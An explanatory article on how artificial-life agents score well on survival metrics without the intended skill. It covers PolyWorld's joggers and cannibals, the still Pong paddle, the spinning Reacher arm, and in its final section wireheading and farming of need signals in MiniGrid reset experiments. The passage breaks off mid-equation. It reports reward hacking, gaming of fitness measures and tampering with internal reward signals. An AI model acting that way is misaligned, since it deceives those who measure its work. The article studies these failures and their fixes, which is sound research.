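# Trivial survival loops and proxy gaming in artificial life agents, and the tests that reveal them

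## Survival scores and the agents they are used on

Artificial life is a field that studies life by building systems with some of the properties of living things. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes it from biology on the grounds that biologists study life as it exists on Earth, while artificial life researchers look for properties that all life would share. Much of the work uses simulated agents, which are programs that sense and act in an artificial world, and researchers often judge these agents by how long they last. A survival metric scores an agent's persistence, for example by the number of steps it stays alive, the size of its population, or the time it keeps its energy and temperature within safe limits. These metrics are easy to record and compare, but an agent can score well without regulating anything, either because its world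 happens to suit a fixed routine or because it changes the measurement instead of its own condition.

### How artificial agents come to behave as they do

*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) sorts artificial life systems by whether they run on software, hardware or chemistry. The hardware systems are mostly robots, which must cope with real forces, noisy sensors and limited energy. The chemical systems include protocells, which are simple artificial compartments. Most systems run entirely in software, and these differ widely in what counts as an individual. Tierra and Avida hold populations of small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Karl Sims's virtual creatures (1994) each have a body and a controller that evolved together in a physics simulation. Neural MMO (2019) is a large shared game world whose agents learn from reward.

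An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into an action at each step. In much recent work, the policy is a neural network produced by evolution or reinforcement learning.

Evolution in a computer, like evolution in nature, needs copying, random variation, and differences in how many copies each variant leaves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways to create those differences. In the first, a researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that ranks the candidates, and breeds from the top of the ranking. Sims did this when he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but they became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. In the second, there is no fitness function. Organisms compete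 for food, processor time or memory, and those that live long enough to reproduce pass on their genomes.

Reinforcement learning changes a policy through experience. At each step the agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. The algorithm usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A designer normally writes the reward function and can make the same mistakes as with a fitness function.

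### Three survival metrics

The simplest metric is the number of steps an agent takes before it dies. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, used it on an agent in a grid of nine cells. The agent has a battery that loses one per cent of its charge at every step. Eating one kind of object adds five per cent, and eating the other kind, a poison, halves the agent's chance of surviving that step. The agent starts without knowing which object is which. After every thousand training episodes, Yoshida froze the policy, ran it a thousand times and took the median lifetime, which grew as training went on. An agent that chose its actions at random could not get past 25 steps. It served as a null agent, a deliberately simple agent used for comparison, and its early death shows that random action is not enough to survive for long in this world.

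An agent's lifetime doesn't show how it survived. An agent that balances its battery can die at the same step as one that happened to start beside a large store of food. Yoshida therefore also recorded battery levels and poison intake. The trained agents died with their batteries near the best level, and their median poison intake was zero, which is much better evidence of regulation than a long life alone.

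When agents can reproduce, researchers often look at whether the population persists. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), agents reproduce while they keep their energy within a range and die when it falls below a threshold. A run lasts a million steps with no reset, and the population grows or shrinks with the supply of resources and the agents' skill at collecting them. *Biomaker CA* (2023), a simulator of plant-like organisms, compares set-ups by the total number of agents and the percentage of runs that end in extinction. In its "persistence" world, four combinations of agent design and mutation method all had an extinction rate of zero, although their average totals ranged from about 448,000 to about 563,000 agents.

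Population counts don't measure how well individual agents survive. A population can persist because its members breed faster than they die, even if each of them lives briefly and manages its energy badly. Its persistence can also depend on the size of the world. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of over 60,000 agents on grids of up to about a million cells, in runs that lasted two million steps or until extinction. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that in a larger population "you're less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on". Agents that persist in a large world might therefore die out in a smaller one.

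The remaining metric is based on the agent's internal state. An essential variable is an internal quantity, such as energy or temperature, that must stay within limits for the agent to survive. The term comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who based a theory of adaptation on it. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) lists body temperature, glucose level and blood pressure as examples in animals. The viability region, sometimes called the "viability zone", is the set of values of the essential variables at which the agent is still alive. A researcher can score an agent by the share of time its variables spend inside chosen bounds. In *EVAAA*, a three-dimensional test environment from 2025, agents have four essential variables to regulate: satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage.

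This metric registers trouble before death, which a step count cannot do, but it does not show why the agent is stable. Body temperature may stay in bounds because the agent seeks shelter when it is cold, or because the simulated weather never turns cold, in which case an agent that did nothing about its temperature could still score perfectly. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a press notice on the project, lists changing temperatures, day-night cycles and predators among the features of EVAAA, so luck is a less likely explanation for stability there.

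### Drive and homeostatic reward

Essential variables can also supply the reward from which an agent learns. The standard way of doing this goes back to 2011 and to Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*. They took up an older idea from psychology, that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a need, and made it exact. Each essential variable has a set point, its ideal value. The drive is a number for how far the variables are from their set points:

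$$D(h_t) = \left( \sum_i |h^*_i - h_{i,t}|^n \right)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the value of variable $i$ at step $t$, $h^*_i$ is its set point, and $m$ and $n$ are constants that shape the curve. With $m = n = 2$ the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. The homeostatic reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

For example, an agent might have a single essential variable, energy, with a set point of 50, and die if its energy drops to 15. With one variable and $m = n$, the drive is the gap between the energy and 50. The agent starts at 40, so its drive is 10. In the first step it eats and its energy rises to 47, which lowers the drive to 3 and gives a reward of 10 − 3 = 7. In the second step it walks and its energy drops to 45, which raises the drive to 5 and gives a reward of 3 − 5 = −2. The reward for eating depends on the agent's current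 energy. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that a meal that rewards a hungry agent gives a negative reward to one already at its set point, because it pushes the variable past the ideal.

The two rewards in the example add up to 5, the starting drive minus the final drive. Undiscounted rewards always add up to this difference, whatever happens in between. Suppose a second agent comes close to death when its energy falls from 40 to 20, then eats its way back to 45. Its rewards are −20 and +25, which also add up to 5. Discounting gives the second agent a lower total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first agent's total is 7 − 1.8 = 5.2 and the second's is −20 + 22.5 = 2.5.

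Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved the general result: when future rewards count for less, the policy that collects the most homeostatic reward is also the policy with the smallest discounted sum of deviations from the set point. For a run without end, provided the drive stays bounded, the reason is visible once the terms are in order:

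$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D(h_0) - (1-\gamma)\left[ D(h_1) + \gamma D(h_2) + \gamma^2 D(h_3) + \dots \right]$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive $D(h_0)$, so it can raise the total only by keeping later drives low. The proof also assumes that the agent's estimate of how an outcome will affect its body has no systematic error. Even then, low drive does not guarantee survival, because an agent can stay close to its set point on average and still die from a single severe deviation.

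Yoshida objected that hand-made rewards do not guarantee survival behaviour, and based the reward on the probability of survival instead. In the nine-cell world, the agent's chance of surviving the next step depends on its battery level. Ignoring poison, the probability is 1 at a charge of 60, about 0.90 at 50 and about 0.41 at 30. The reward is the logarithm of this probability. It changes gradually instead of abruptly at the edge of the viability region, so the agent has something to learn from before it dies.

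### Proxy gaming and Goodhart's law

Proxy gaming is scoring well on a measure without having the property the measure stands for. Sims used speed as a measure of walking or crawling, and his creatures moved fast without doing either. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the broader and better-known version, that any measure loses its value once people start aiming at it, and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind the law. One is imperfect correlation. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who are poor at the game. Another,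 harder to foresee, is that strong optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old correlation no longer holds.

A proxy can still be useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi model the measure as the goal plus an error and examine how the goal changes among higher and higher scorers. If the goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising, even though its correlation with the measure fades to zero among the top scorers. They also construct a case in which huge errors are much more likely than under a bell curve and tend to occur when the goal is low, so the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises. A world in which some worthless routine earns an unlimited lifetime looks more like this second case. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers a simpler check, which is whether the proxy ranks the alternatives in the same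 order as the true objective. A survival metric fails this check as a measure of regulation whenever an agent that regulates scores below one that does not.

### What there is to game when survival is the only test

Sims selected creatures using a formula, which he could get wrong. Selection by survival alone uses no such formula, and a count of survivors is accurate, so it can seem that there is nothing to game.

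The weak point is the researcher's inference from survival to some richer ability, which can be wrong even when the survival count is correct. Researchers seldom care about survival for its own sake. They take it as a sign of an ability such as skilled foraging or self-maintenance. An agent is self-maintaining if its own activity maintains the conditions it needs to exist and adjusts as those conditions change. Ashby's work on adaptation and the later biological theory of autopoiesis both try to make this idea precise.

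In the large grid worlds of Bejjani and colleagues, agents receive no reward, and their policies change only by mutation when a parent copies itself. In one run, every agent that began on dry land had died from lack of water by step 5,000, while the agents in the water had multiplied on the rich supplies available there from the start. The population was at an early peak, but it did not yet contain policies that could seek out resources efficiently. The head count was therefore a misleading measure of foraging skill, even though no agent had exploited a bug or a badly written formula.

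Bejjani and colleagues examine the agents' behaviour rather than relying on the head count, and they vary the agents' senses to see what changes. Agents with a compass became much better at long trips inland for resources than agents without one, and did so more consistently in larger worlds.

Someone who studies evolution for its own sake could fairly say that a population living off a lucky starting position has done nothing wrong, since it has adapted to its world, as long as the conclusion is limited to that world. But researchers also design the world, and its rules largely determine which agents reproduce, much as a fitness function does. Bejjani and colleagues decided what resources a birth requires and how energy grows back, and they chose rules meant to make survival somewhat harder than gathering a single kind of food. A designer can misjudge such rules, as Sims misjudged his formula,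 and leave agents a way to survive without the intended skill. This happened in PolyWorld, a simulated ecology of the 1990s.

The simplest result of such a misjudgement is a trivial survival loop, a short, repeated routine that keeps the survival metric high only because of particular features of one world. For example, an agent that circles the same eight cells, past a plant that regrows every eight steps, can live as long as the simulation runs, but it will starve if the plant starts to regrow somewhere else.

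## Fixed routines that keep a simulated agent alive

An agent that walks an eight-cell loop past a regrowing plant meets all four conditions for a trivial survival loop. Its routine is short compared with its lifetime, and it repeats it for life. It takes the same steps whether its energy is high or low. It survives only because the plant happens to regrow in the same place every eight steps.

Insensitivity to the agent's own condition is a claim about what the agent would do if that condition were different. Let $\pi(a \mid o, h)$ be the probability that the policy picks action $a$ when the agent senses surroundings $o$ and its essential variables have the values $h$. The policy is insensitive if

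$$\pi(a \mid o, h) \approx \pi(a \mid o, h')$$

for any two values $h$ and $h'$ in the viability region. An open-loop policy, a sequence of actions that does not depend on what the agent senses, always meets this condition. An agent that reacts to its surroundings can meet it too, as long as it ignores its own energy.

Here, a feature of the world is an accident if a researcher could change it and agents could still live in that world. Let $J(\pi, W)$ be the survival metric of policy $\pi$ in world $W$. A trivial survival loop has a high $J(\pi, W)$ but a low $J(\pi, W')$ in some changed world $W'$ where another policy still scores well. This last condition is needed because every agent starves in a world without food, whether or not it follows a loop.

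Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, used a rough measure of insensitivity to inputs. Their agents eat grass on a grid, and each agent's network receives eleven inputs, including nearby grass, nearby agents, its own energy and its age. The researchers ran each network on random inputs and discarded any agent that chose the same action at least 90 per cent of the time. Together with filters for lifespan and foraging, this reduced about 5.6 million agents to 243.

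The 90 per cent filter catches an agent that always walks the same way, but not one that follows the grass and ignores its hunger. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from a preliminary experiment that lived for 434 steps and chose its most common action only 27 per cent of the time. They approximated its network with a short formula in which the agent goes left, up or right towards the most grass, and goes down once its age reading exceeds all three grass readings. The formula matched all but three of 512 test actions without using the agent's energy. This agent isn't following a trivial survival loop, because it goes where the grass is, but its varied behaviour is not evidence that it regulates its energy. The filter's random inputs may also differ from those an agent meets in life, so the filter can wrongly pass or reject an agent.

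### The early populations of PolyWorld

Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld produced several populations that lived by fixed routines. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes agents that live on a flat plane where food grows at random places. Each agent sees a strip of coloured pixels, and its neural network also receives its energy level and a random number. The network controls seven behaviours, including eating, mating, fighting, moving and turning. Two agents produce a child when they overlap and both have a sufficiently active mating neuron. Yaeger counted a run as successful once births alone kept up the population. From then on, the program itself added no new agents, and survival was the only test.

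Every action costs energy. The total cost of one step is

$$s \left( \sum_b c_b a_b + n + f \right)$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of behaviour $b$, $c_b$ is its price, $n$ is the cost of running the brain, $f$ is a fixed drain and $s$ is the agent's strength. Even an agent that does nothing loses energy, so it might seem that only a competent forager could last.

The first successful population in PolyWorld, the "frenetic joggers", ran straight ahead at full speed with their eating and mating neurons always active. The world had no barriers, and an agent that crossed one edge reappeared at the opposite one, so a straight path never ended. Food and other agents were plentiful enough for the joggers to run into both by chance. They came to dominate the world and did so until the simulation ended. They are PolyWorld's clearest case of a trivial survival loop, since their behaviour was constant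 and a single long wall would have interrupted it.

The "indolent cannibals" hardly moved. They stayed close to their parents and children, mated with them, killed them and ate them. Yaeger found them most often in runs where newborns received energy that their parents did not have to provide. PolyWorld keeps two energy stores for each agent. An attack drains only the health store, and the agent dies when that store is empty. Its carcass still provides the energy left in its food store, so a newborn killed in an attack was a good meal.

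Suppose, for illustration, that a newborn starts with 50 units of energy and that the adults use 10 units to produce and kill it. If they eat it at once, they gain a net 40 units, because the birth created the newborn's 50. Yaeger later changed the rule so that each parent gave up a fraction of its own energy, set by its genes, and the child started with the total. If the parents supply the 50 units themselves, they lose 10 units over the same cycle.

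After the change, the behaviour occurred only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where agents with poor control of their movements tended to collect. In *Polyworld Movies*, his later commentary on recorded runs, Yaeger says he still sometimes saw clusters and moving swarms, but never again the static cannibal populations.

Similar populations still appeared when Yaeger removed the food that a dead agent normally leaves behind, and he concluded that their main benefit was a ready supply of mates. It may also have helped that newborns' energy was not taken from their parents. If every child is born with a full store of energy, a family line can continue without any of its members eating, provided that they mate before their energy runs out. Taking that energy from the parents would end this way of life too.

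The "edge runners" spent most of their lives running around the border of the world. The border kept them from falling off, and because dead agents turn into food, runners who died along the route fed those who came after. An agent could find a mate by running slightly faster or slower than the others, turning round, or stopping. *Polyworld Movies* reports that the program also limited the population size, and the edge runners bred fast enough to reach the limit, which prevented agents with other behaviours from reproducing.

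In one run, the edge runners later evolved to stop near the end of their lives and produce three or four children with passing runners. Their networks had no input for age, so something else must have triggered the stop. It could have been a gradual change in the network as it learned, or a falling energy level, which would mean these agents were at least partly sensitive to their own condition.

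The "dervishes" lived in a world with open edges, where an agent that crossed one died at once. They turned constantly, which kept them away from the edges but still let them find food and mates. The strategy lasted for hundreds of generations, while their fighting kept changing as waves of more and less aggressive behaviour spread through the population. A fixed way of moving can therefore persist in agents that are still evolving in other ways.

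Yaeger noted that all four ways of life would have worked just as well if the agents had been blind. This is good evidence that the routines did not depend on sight, but weaker evidence that they ignored the agent's energy, which reached the network through a separate input.

### Later PolyWorld agents and moving food

Some later agents were more responsive. A few grazed, slowing down when they came upon food. Yaeger describes the skill as noticing that one's energy is rising and staying put until it stops rising. Grazing did not appear in the early simulations and was still uncommon when he wrote. In the most recent run he described, agents sought out food and circled it while they ate.

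In a later experiment, all the food appeared in one quarter of the world for a short time, then in the next quarter, and so on around the world in a repeating cycle. According to *Polyworld Movies*, the agents largely ignored the food at first but evolved to reach each new patch fairly quickly. This rules out a routine that stays in one place, but not a timed one, because the food always moved in the same order and an agent that circled the world at the right speed would keep meeting it without looking for it.

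Griffith and Yaeger's *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* reports that PolyWorld agents repeatedly spread themselves over unequal food patches in a nearly optimal way. A population of joggers or edge runners would be unlikely to do this. However, the result is evidence more about the population than about any one agent, since extra births near a rich patch could partly match the number of agents to the food supply even if no agent chose where to go.

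A complex brain does not prevent an agent from settling into a useless routine. In another run with moving food, Yaeger bred agents for the complexity of their neural activity, and this complexity grew to about three times the level of earlier runs. The agents' behaviour changed over time, but they never paid much attention to the food. Yaeger (2009) reports more generally in *How Evolution Guides Complexity* that neural complexity goes together with adapted behaviour only when natural selection has produced it.

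### Games in which the only aim is to stay alive

In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) turned familiar games and robot tasks into tests of survival. Each agent is a small neural network that occupies one cell in a row. At every step it has some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. Agents receive no reward, but those that live longer leave more copies.

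Their simplest task shows that an agent can live indefinitely without following a fixed loop. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it, and dies if the pole tips too far. The first 200 agents lived about 100 steps on average, and an agent that never died appeared some time after the 300th. An upright pole is unstable, so a controller normally has to respond to its tilt to keep it from falling.

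A simpler routine kept agents alive in Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Schmidgall and Hays made the agent die when its opponent scored, and it had no energy to regulate. Early agents returned the ball normally and occasionally won points, but later ones held the paddle still. The program controlling the opposing paddle is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation. If the agent keeps its paddle in a certain position, the opponent returns the ball to the same spot forever, so the agent never loses a point and never dies.

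In one version of Boxing, a single punch from the opponent was fatal. The agents evolved to stand in a corner of the ring and punch rapidly with the arm farther from the corner. The opponent kept walking into the punches, backing away, moving around and coming back, without ever throwing a punch, until the two-minute timer ran out. The agents' punches were wild at first but became better timed. The routine may therefore have come to depend on where the opponent stood, but it still relied on a flaw in one opponent.

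Space Invaders rewards a player for shooting all the aliens, but in the survival version the agent's life ended when the game did, so the agents shot every alien except one and kept dodging its fire. Another version of Boxing ended early if either boxer reached 100 points, and there the agents learned to stay ahead without scoring too quickly. Both behaviours are proxy gaming if lifetime is meant to measure skill at winning, but they are not trivial survival loops, because dodging shots and managing a lead require the agent to respond to what is happening. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, calls this "reward hacking" when the measure is a fitness function.

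### Adding a metabolism

To get more useful behaviour, Schmidgall and Hays gave some tasks a metabolism, a store of energy that drains over time and that the agent refills by doing what the designer wants. They say that these foraging tasks tend to be harder to exploit, and some of their results support this. In the tank game BattleZone, agents without a metabolism avoided the enemy and drove around aimlessly, because destroying enemies makes the game harder. Agents that had to destroy enemies to refill their energy destroyed a median of 102 per game.

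The Reacher task is a counterexample. An arm with two links lies on a flat surface, and the agent gains energy when the arm's tip touches a target, which then moves elsewhere. The evolved arms spun rapidly in a circle while folding and extending the second link, rather than guiding the tip to each target as expected. This swept the tip over every possible target position before their energy ran out, so they could survive indefinitely. The routine ended only when Schmidgall and Hays made movement use energy, after which the arms moved slowly and precisely towards the targets.

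The metabolism failed at first because it drained energy over time but not for movement. An agent that uses the same energy whether it searches carefully or sweeps the whole surface gains little from finding out where the target is. In PolyWorld, movement used energy from the start, but joggers still flourished because food was plentiful. Draining energy for movement therefore works only if the drain is large compared with the energy a blind sweep brings in.

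In another task, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah gained energy by moving forward. The agents soon ran well enough never to die, and Schmidgall and Hays saw less room for creative solutions here because the task is so direct. Long survival in such a task is weak evidence that the agent senses anything, however. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) produces walking and running with one oscillator for each joint:

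$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the desired position of joint $i$, $a_i$ sets the size of the swing, $\theta_i$ is a phase that advances with time, $\varphi_i$ shifts the timing and $b_i$ sets the centre. The equation uses no sensor input. The method needs only tens of parameters, and it transferred from simulation to a real robot in a test where deep reinforcement learning failed. A fixed rhythm can thus be a good engineering solution, and it becomes a trivial survival loop only when a modest change in the world would kill the agent that relies on it.

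Schmidgall and Hays present the first solution they obtained for each task rather than selecting the most striking. Their cases are good evidence that such exploits arise readily, but one solution per task is not enough to estimate how likely another run is to find the same one.

### Alternating food and poison

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied how a network can learn something new without losing what it already knows. Their simulated organisms meet four food items in summer and four others in winter. In each season, two items are nutritious and two are poisonous. The program reassigns which are which for each lifetime, so evolution cannot build the answer into the network. An organism has to learn by eating an item and receiving a reward or a punishment, and then remember the summer foods through the winter. Each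 network has eight inputs for the items, two for reward and punishment, and one output that determines whether the organism eats.

In an early version of the experiment, some networks scored very well with almost no internal neurons or connections. They ignored most of their sensory input, including the identity of the food. Lehman and colleagues explain that the program had always alternated food and poison. The networks had evolved to reverse their response after the most recent reward, so they alternated between eating and refusing with perfect timing.

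This case is very close to a trivial survival loop, because the networks repeated a two-step routine for life and ignored the food they were supposed to judge. However, the networks did use the reward signal, so they were not strictly open-loop, and their score counted correct food choices rather than survival. The researchers broke the routine by shuffling the order of the items, and the published experiment uses a random order each day.

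Shuffling leaves a little of the old pattern in place. An organism meets each of the four items once a day, so after a nutritious one, two of the other three are poisonous. Within a day, guessing that the next item will be the opposite kind is therefore right two times in three. An organism that learned which items were poisonous could do far better, so the remaining pattern was probably too weak to matter.

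### What the routines exploit

The documented cases make use of five kinds of feature.

| Feature of the world | Routines that depend on it | A change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | Cannibals that ate newborns; the spinning Reacher arm | Charge for births and for movement |
| A deterministic opponent | The motionless Pong paddle; the corner in Boxing | Vary how the opponent plays |
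| Regular timing | Alternate eating and refusing; perhaps the pursuit of food that moves in a fixed order | Randomise the order and the intervals |
| Geometry | Joggers, edge runners and dervishes | Add, move or remove walls and edges |
| The end of the episode | The last alien spared in Space Invaders; slow scoring in Boxing | Let the agent's life continue after a win |

Many routines depend on more than one feature of the simulated world. The joggers needed both plentiful food and a world without edges, and the edge runners needed both carcasses and a border.

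Free energy can also come from errors in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that Karl Sims's simulator approximated motion step by step, and errors could build up during fast movement. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A later simulator of soft robots used longer time steps for bodies with few cells. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, and the program pushed them out with a force that carried the robot along. No rule gave these creatures energy, so reading the rules would not have revealed the exploit.

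The shape of the map may also explain a recent result from Bejjani and colleagues, whose agents must travel inland for resources and return to water. On island and isthmus maps, populations with a compass evolved such trips in all four runs and never died out. Two of the four runs ended in extinction on a lake map, and one did on a channel map. The researchers suggest that an agent on the island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or straight west, while the lake and channel maps allow no equally simple rule. This remains a hypothesis, and four runs per map are few. The agents also sense how much water they carry, so they may turn back when they are thirsty. That would make their behaviour more than a trivial survival loop, even if their way of returning to water works only on certain maps.

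None of these agents altered its own reading of its energy or health, which is another way to score well without being well.

### Why a patch often leads to another exploit

In Pong, Schmidgall and Hays tried to stop the endless rally by requiring the agent to score points at regular intervals or die. The patch failed because the agents evolved to hold the paddle in a different position, where the ball could bounce off its side as well as its front. From there they occasionally scored and never lost a point. This is perfect play by the rules of the game, and it would be enough if the only goal were a high score, but the agents still had not learned to play against an opponent that behaves differently.

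The first fix to a fitness function can fail. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that did not move. He then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started out lowest. In response, some evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and gave a score almost ten times better than before. A first fix also failed with Avida organisms that stopped replicating when a researcher tested them.

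A patch stops one routine from scoring well, but it doesn't change how evolution searches the remaining policies. Selection favours whichever of the variants produced by mutation score well, and Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result. For example, a network can keep a paddle still much more easily than it can track the ball. If another loophole is easy to reach, the population is likely to find it before evolving the intended skill.

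The patches that worked removed the feature that made the routine work. Shuffling the food removed its regular order, and penalizing movement meant the Reacher arm could no longer sweep freely. Sims let each creature fall and settle before he measured its speed, so it had already used up the energy stored in its height. Krcah's new formula, by contrast, still rewarded falling, and the new rule in Pong left the opponent as predictable as before.

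Even a well-chosen fix addresses only the feature that the designer has noticed. When Yaeger made parents give up energy for their children, he ended the supply of free energy, but clumsy agents still gathered in the corners of the world, where they could easily find mates.

### The objection that a loop is a real adaptation

A biologist might reply that these are legitimate ways of life. Many animals do very little and stay in one place. An adult barnacle, for example, is cemented to a rock and sweeps food from the passing water. Natural selection favours what works in the conditions that actually occur, and an ability to cope with other conditions may waste resources. Yaeger himself remarks that single-celled organisms may be as well adapted as more complex ones. On this view, the joggers had found a stable niche, and its regularities were accidents only in the sense that a programmer could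 have chosen others.

The objection is right that these routines are adaptive. The joggers sustained their population without help, and the dervishes did so for hundreds of generations in a world where careless movement was fatal. Yaeger found a scientific use for these populations as "null hypotheses" about animal behaviour. If simulated agents gather in corners and follow walls merely because the walls block their simple paths, a biologist who sees real animals do the same should not assume an elaborate strategy.

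The joggers differ from sessile animals in that they moved constantly but ran in the same way whatever happened to them. A barnacle stays in one place but responds to threats. It closes its shell plates when the tide exposes it, which keeps it from drying out, and opens them when the water returns. Staying in one place is therefore not a sign of a trivial survival loop.

A researcher goes wrong by inferring from survival that the agents can regulate their energy. The population record shows only that the agents sustain themselves in this world, and a policy that ignores energy would have produced the same record. A biologist can call the routine an adaptation and still agree that the claim about energy regulation needs other evidence.

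Yaeger compares PolyWorld's organisms with Farmer and Belin's list of properties of life, which includes stability under perturbations. As evidence of this stability, he says that the organisms can survive small changes to their environment, and that whole species reappeared in different simulations, with and without various errors in the program. The reappearance of a species is evidence that evolution readily finds the same routine again, but not that an individual can cope when its surroundings change. For example, joggers could evolve repeatedly in borderless worlds and still starve if they met a wall.

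## Agents that satisfy the need signal instead of the need

An agent that circles past a regrowing plant depends on luck, but it does eat. If it has a hunger signal, the signal falls because food has reached its body. An agent that learns from such a signal may also find ways to lower it without feeding the body. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) distinguishes two of these ways. Farming means repeating an event in the world that counts as relief, such as picking up a key, dropping it, and picking it up again. Tampering, also known as wireheading, means changing the signal's reading directly.

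Suppose a simulated animal has a hunger signal that falls whenever food touches its tongue.

| What the animal does | Food on the tongue | Hunger signal | Energy in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks a fixed loop and swallows a plant on each lap | Yes | Falls | Rises |
| Takes a morsel, spits it out and takes it again (farming) | Yes, repeatedly | Falls | Keeps draining |
| Sets the signal to zero (tampering) | No | Falls | Keeps draining |

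The hunger signal behaves the same way in all three cases. Recording the animal's energy separately reveals both the spitting and the reset, and recording what touched its tongue distinguishes the two. The animal on the fixed loop has an accurate hunger signal as long as the plant doesn't move.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes an imagined case of farming, in which a laundry agent rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes soils the clean ones so that it can wash them again. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced an early theoretical model of tampering, the "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own inputs however it likes. Metoyer's experiments gave trained agents the opportunity both to farm and to tamper.

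### Three needs and a reset action

Metoyer used two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of cells. Solving the puzzle on step $t$ out of a maximum of $T$ gives a reward of $1 - 0.9t/T$, and failing gives no reward.

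The agent also has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount $g$ at every step. A view that is new in this episode lowers the explore need by 0.1. Picking something up clears the grasp need, and changing the state of a door clears the open need. KeyCorridor has stricter rules, under which only the key and the opening of the locked door count. The drive is the sum of the squared needs,

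$$D(h) = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2$$

so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The agent's homeostatic reward is, as usual, the fall in drive from one step to the next.

These needs represent progress on a puzzle rather than a body's need for food or warmth, and the agent doesn't die when they reach 1. The experiments therefore test whether a need signal stays connected to its purpose, and they bear on survival only by analogy.

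MiniGrid includes an action called "done" that has no effect in either puzzle. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero, so taking it at the start of an episode immediately earned a reward of 0.75.

The agents trained for two million steps per run with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO adjusts the policy according to each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. Most runs, but not all, used a common step called normalisation, which rescales the advantages within each small batch of experience. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training.

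| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the reset solved 2 of 80 runs, while agents without it solved 71 of 80 from the same random seeds. The agents with the reset picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and their episodes ran close to the time limit.

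A need signal that the agent could reset was worse than no need signal. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey from the puzzle's own reward alone. Adding the needs at the slower growth rate raised this to 20, but also letting the agent reset the need signal cut it to 1. In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded on the puzzle's reward alone.

### The telescoping bound

It would be natural to blame the reward for paying too well for pressing the button. It cannot, because the total an agent can earn from its needs has a ceiling. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of the rewards is

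$$G = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}(D_{T-1} - D_T)$$

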